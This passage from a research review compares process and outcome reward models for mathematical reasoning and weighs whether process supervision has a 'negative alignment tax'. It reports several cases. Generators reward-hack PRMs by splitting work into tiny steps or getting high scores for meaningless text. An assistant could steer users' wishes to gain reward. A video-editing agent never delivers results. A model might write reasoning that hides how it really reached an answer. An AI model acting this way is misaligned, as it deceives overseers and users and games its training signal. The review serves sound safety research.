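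The measurements only partly support the length explanation. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at telling right answers from wrong ones. But across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over voting was only −0.06 for the score-only PRM, compared with −0.61 for the PRM that writes out its checks. The filtering of that second PRM's training data also removed many long solutions, because it kept a written check only if the verdicts matched the step labels.

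The last explanation is that PRMs may reject solutions that recover from a mistake, because their training usually treats everything after the first mistake as wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and the PRMs did much worse on these than the ORMs. However, while some of these solutions may correct their mistake, others reach the right answer by luck. Developers train PRMs to reject lucky solutions, but a test based on final answers counts those rejections as failures.

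### Training on both kinds of label

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a PRM that allows for recovery. For every step it estimates a *break* probability α, the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was sound until then, and a *repair* probability β, the chance that the step fixes an earlier mistake. If q is the probability that the reasoning is sound, each step updates it as follows:

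q(after) = q(before) × (1 − α) + (1 − q(before)) × β.

If q has dropped to 0.10 after an apparent mistake and the next step seems to correct it, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.80, q rises to about 0.82. If β were always zero, q could never rise, and its final value would be the product of the (1 − α) terms, which is the rule Lightman and colleagues used.

The final value of q depends on every step, so an outcome label also helps to train the estimates for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues took step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and added three solutions with outcome labels for each one with step labels. They then trained versions of the same model, each on only one kind of label. The best-of-N column averages results for N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, on the 500 MATH problems and with six generators.

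| Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Training on outcome labels alone worked almost as well for choosing answers as training on both kinds of label, with a difference of 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. The combination was clearly better than either kind alone for finding mistakes. The model trained only on step labels had less data, so its lower best-of-N score doesn't show that a step label is worth less than an outcome label. Gan and colleagues report only averages over N, which can't show whether any gap widened as N grew.

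One of the six generators came from DeepSeek's R1 family, whose models often revise their own reasoning. Picking one of its solutions at random gave the right answer 51.6% of the time, while a conventional PRM trained on the same human step labels chose the right answer only 46.0% of the time. The model trained on both kinds of label reached 63.3%. This fits Lee and colleagues' point about recovery, but the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 61.0% on the same generator without any repair mechanism, so better step labels may also solve much of the problem.

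### How a small difference can grow with N

None of these experiments explains why two reward models that perform about equally well at small N should perform differently at large N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, October 2026) offers one possible reason. Its theory starts from the fact that best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct solution outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. As N grows, the result depends less on the average scores of the two groups and more on their extremes.

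Suppose that the scores of right solutions follow a bell curve with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong solutions follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the group with the larger spread gains more from each increase in n. If right solutions score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, the wrong group's top score eventually catches up. Setting the two top scores equal gives the turnover point

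n* = exp(Δμ² / 2(σw − σc)²),

where Δμ = μc − μw. The exponential makes n* very sensitive to the spreads. With Δμ = 1, a spread difference of 0.4 gives an n* of about 23, a difference of 0.3 gives about 259, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 270,000.

The next table applies this model to two invented reward models. The generator is correct half the time, Δμ is 1, and the scores of correct solutions have a standard deviation of 1.

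| N | Success rate when σw = 1.4 (n* ≈ 23) | Success rate when σw = 1.3 (n* ≈ 259) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| 100 | about 57% | about 68% |
| 1,000 | about 37% | about 58% |

The reward models perform almost equally when choosing between two solutions, but differ by about 20 points when choosing among a thousand. The table also shows that n* is only a rough guide. The second reward model performs best at an N well below 259, because the formula estimates when the wrong solutions' top score catches up, not the best N.

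Yano and colleagues tested the theory on Brown and colleagues' collection of 10,000 solutions per problem, which they scored with six reward models. Correct solutions had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline are common in practice.

If step labels make a reward model less likely to give very high scores to wrong solutions, the theory would explain why the PRM's lead grew with N in the experiments by OpenAI and by Wang and colleagues. It would also explain why OpenAI's ORM got slightly worse on easy problems. Yano and colleagues did not compare a PRM with an ORM, so applying their theory here is an inference. Testing it would require scoring the same solutions with both kinds of reward model and comparing the spread of scores among the wrong ones.

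## The claim of a negative alignment tax

An *alignment tax* is the performance a developer loses by using a safer method. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) were early users of the term, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tried to make language models helpful, honest and harmless by placing a long prompt of 14 invented conversations before each request. They then tested whether the prompt made the models worse at other work, such as writing Python programs. Small models usually got worse, while large ones did about as well with the prompt as without it.

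The tax matters because developers feel pressure to release their most capable model and may skip a safety method that makes it less capable. Lightman and colleagues cited Askell's paper and a 2022 OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training with human feedback as evidence that safer methods can reduce performance. They then claimed that process supervision has a *negative* tax, which would give even a developer with no interest in safety a reason to use it.

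### OpenAI's argument

Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved step by step. Outcome supervision rewards a result as a proxy for the behaviour people wanted, and in the worst case a model learns to get that result in some other way. Lightman and colleagues also expected process supervision to produce reasoning that is easier for people to follow. Process supervision, the safer method by this argument, also scored higher, 78.2% against 72.4%. They did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics, and in the announcement published with the paper they limited the claim to "at least in the math domain".

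This argument combines the claim that a PRM selects better solutions than an ORM with the claim that a generator trained with process supervision is safer. The experiment measured the first but could not test the second, because the team left the generator unchanged. The announcement blurs this distinction by describing process supervision as training "the model" to produce reasoning that humans endorse.

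An early objection was that the experiments show an improvement in capability and are relevant to safety only by analogy. This describes the experiments correctly, since the headline scores count only final answers and don't measure the quality of the reasoning. The best reply is in the paper's introduction, which cites Uesato and colleagues as having shown that process supervision reduces errors in the reasoning trace. Those errors have some bearing on safety, because checking final answers against a key can't reveal them.

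### What happened when DeepMind trained the generator

Uesato and colleagues did train their generator, using a simple form of reinforcement learning. The generator wrote 96 attempts at each problem, a selection rule kept some of them, and the generator trained on those before the cycle started again. They tried three rules:

- Final-answer training kept solutions that reached the right answer.
- ORM training kept the solution with the highest ORM score.
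- PRM training worked one step at a time. The generator proposed 96 versions of the next step, and the PRM chose which one to continue from.

Some generators started as a plain language model prompted with five worked examples. Others were first trained to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. At test time, a reward model also chose among 96 solutions. This was the PRM for the last row of the table and the ORM for the other rows.

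| Starting point | Training rule | Trace error, with range across raters | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Five examples | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answers | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

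Uesato and colleagues emphasize that trace error was 12.4% with final-answer training and 3.8% with their best process-based method. The process-based method also had lower final-answer error, which looks like a negative tax, but the two generators had different starting points. Step labels made no measurable difference among the three generators that started from human-written solutions. Their trace error differed by at most 0.4 points, or about one of the 200 solutions that raters inspected for each method.

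Training against the ORM cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels, probably because the ORM had learned to judge steps anyway. Using the ORM to select answers also mattered. When majority voting replaced it, the generator that was trained first on human-written solutions and then on final answers had a trace error of 12.1%. Imitating human solutions is a kind of process supervision in Uesato's broad sense, so the experiment supports teaching a model how people reason, but it gives little support for paying people to label steps.

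### Tampering, and subjects other than mathematics

Uesato and colleagues made another safety argument, which they did not test. An assistant rewarded for its user's overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering the user towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. This is a case of *tampering*, in which a system corrupts the feedback it learns from. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, a later change in the user's wishes can't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence the user, but training would no longer encourage it to. Developers could also penalise tampering, but only where they can detect it.

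The argument works only if each step is labelled on its own merits. Monte Carlo step labels depend on the result, so in this example they would favour the manipulative step. PRMs trained on the automatic labels that made them affordable may therefore keep the performance gain but lose the protection against tampering.

Manipulation also illustrates why Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to differ more outside mathematics, since it may improve the outcome, unlike most false steps in a calculation. This strengthens the safety case for process supervision but makes a negative tax less likely. If bad behaviour raises the score, a method that prevents it will tend to score lower. The nearest evidence on performance comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that the basic PRM and ORM roughly tied across 14 subjects. However, they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions,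 which leave little room for manipulation.

### The price of the labels

The 5.8-point gain in OpenAI's experiment does not account for the cost of the labels. Lightman and colleagues collected nearly 1.1 million step labels to get the 800,000 they used, while the ORM's labels needed no human work. A full account of the tax would include what else the labelling budget could have bought, such as a larger reward model or more samples.

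The extra cost of process supervision shrinks where no answer key exists, but it can be large where results are easy to measure and steps are hard to judge. In chip design, an example from Uesato and colleagues, a program can measure a layout's area and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert. The cost of process supervision could rise steeply as models take on work that few people understand.

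### Why DeepSeek rejected PRMs

DeepSeek trained R1, one of the first widely used reasoning models, without a PRM. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first version, R1-Zero, received rewards only for correct final answers and the right output format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
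- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" during training, and retraining it to keep up takes extra computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek also acknowledged that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions, so its conclusion doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. Best-of-N searches a limited set of solutions from a fixed generator. Reinforcement learning updates the generator thousands of times toward whatever the reward model scores highly, which creates far more opportunities to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This also weakens the claim that process supervision is inherently safer, because a PRM only approximates human approval, and a generator can learn to exploit it just as it can exploit an outcome measure.

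DeepSeek measured a small positive alignment tax. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the team added a reward for keeping to one language when training R1. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

### Step rewards return

Researchers have since found ways to use step rewards in training, mostly by limiting how much the generator can gain from them. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that under one way of calculating rewards, the generator learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which defeated the purpose of checking steps. In another case, the PRM gave high scores to meaningless text. The remedy was to add rewards for checked final answers.

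In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the PRM only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. The steps before the mistake received a partial reward, and a correct solution received the full reward. They compared this method's average accuracy over eight mathematics and science benchmarks with that of outcome-only training and of a simpler method that averages the PRM's scores into the reward.

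| Generator | Outcome only | PRM scores mixed in | PRM locates first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The same PRM therefore helped or hurt depending on how the team used it. The successful method also led to reward hacking. Generators learned to split their work into many tiny steps, which put more text before the first mistake, until the team stopped rewarding the last section of text before that mistake.

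Human labels did not prevent hacking either. For *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and another without any labels, using a language model's own estimates of where each solution first goes wrong. With one 7-billion-parameter generator, training against the human-labelled PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while training against the unsupervised PRM remained stable for the whole run. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, the unsupervised PRM led to an average accuracy of 47.3% on three test sets, compared with 43.2% for training on checked answers. It eventually failed with a third generator. These results show that step rewards can improve performance with little human labelling, but OpenAI's safety argument relied on people endorsing the steps, and nobody had done so here.

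Broader comparisons are also favourable. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), four methods of rewarding steps beat outcome-only training in seven of eight comparisons on text tasks and in all eight on tasks with images. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) applies step rewards to an AI agent that edits videos. With a fixed weight on step rewards, the agent kept gathering evidence and often never delivered a result. It hit the limit in 44.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. Reducing the weight during training solved most of the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training, and gained more on a fourth.

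Accounting for computation can reverse the ranking of process and outcome rewards even where reward hacking doesn't. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested step rewards based on Monte Carlo continuations. GRPO, the training algorithm that DeepSeek used, compares several solutions to the same problem and normally gives every part of a solution equal credit. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with step rewards scored 1.5 points higher than one trained with outcome rewards alone. But the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated, so when both models were limited to the same amount of generated text, the step-reward model got 50 updates and the outcome-only model got 584. The step-reward model then finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. The extra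 computation comes from sampling continuations throughout training. Liu and colleagues' ready-made PRM made each training step only about 1.1 times as long.

### Does approved reasoning stay honest?

The safety argument also depends on the written steps showing how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the steps may not show this, because most of the computation happens inside the network and the text need not describe it. They thought this especially important in areas where a model might deceive. A PRM scores only the text, so training against it rewards steps that look sound, whether or not the model relied on them. A generator could learn to write an acceptable derivation for an answer it had reached some other way.

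Trace error can't detect this, since it measures whether the written steps are valid. Researchers could test for it better by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, or by giving the model a hint and checking whether its reasoning mentions using the hint. To learn how step rewards affect honesty, they would need to run such tests on the same generator before and after training, and compare the results with those from an outcome-trained generator.
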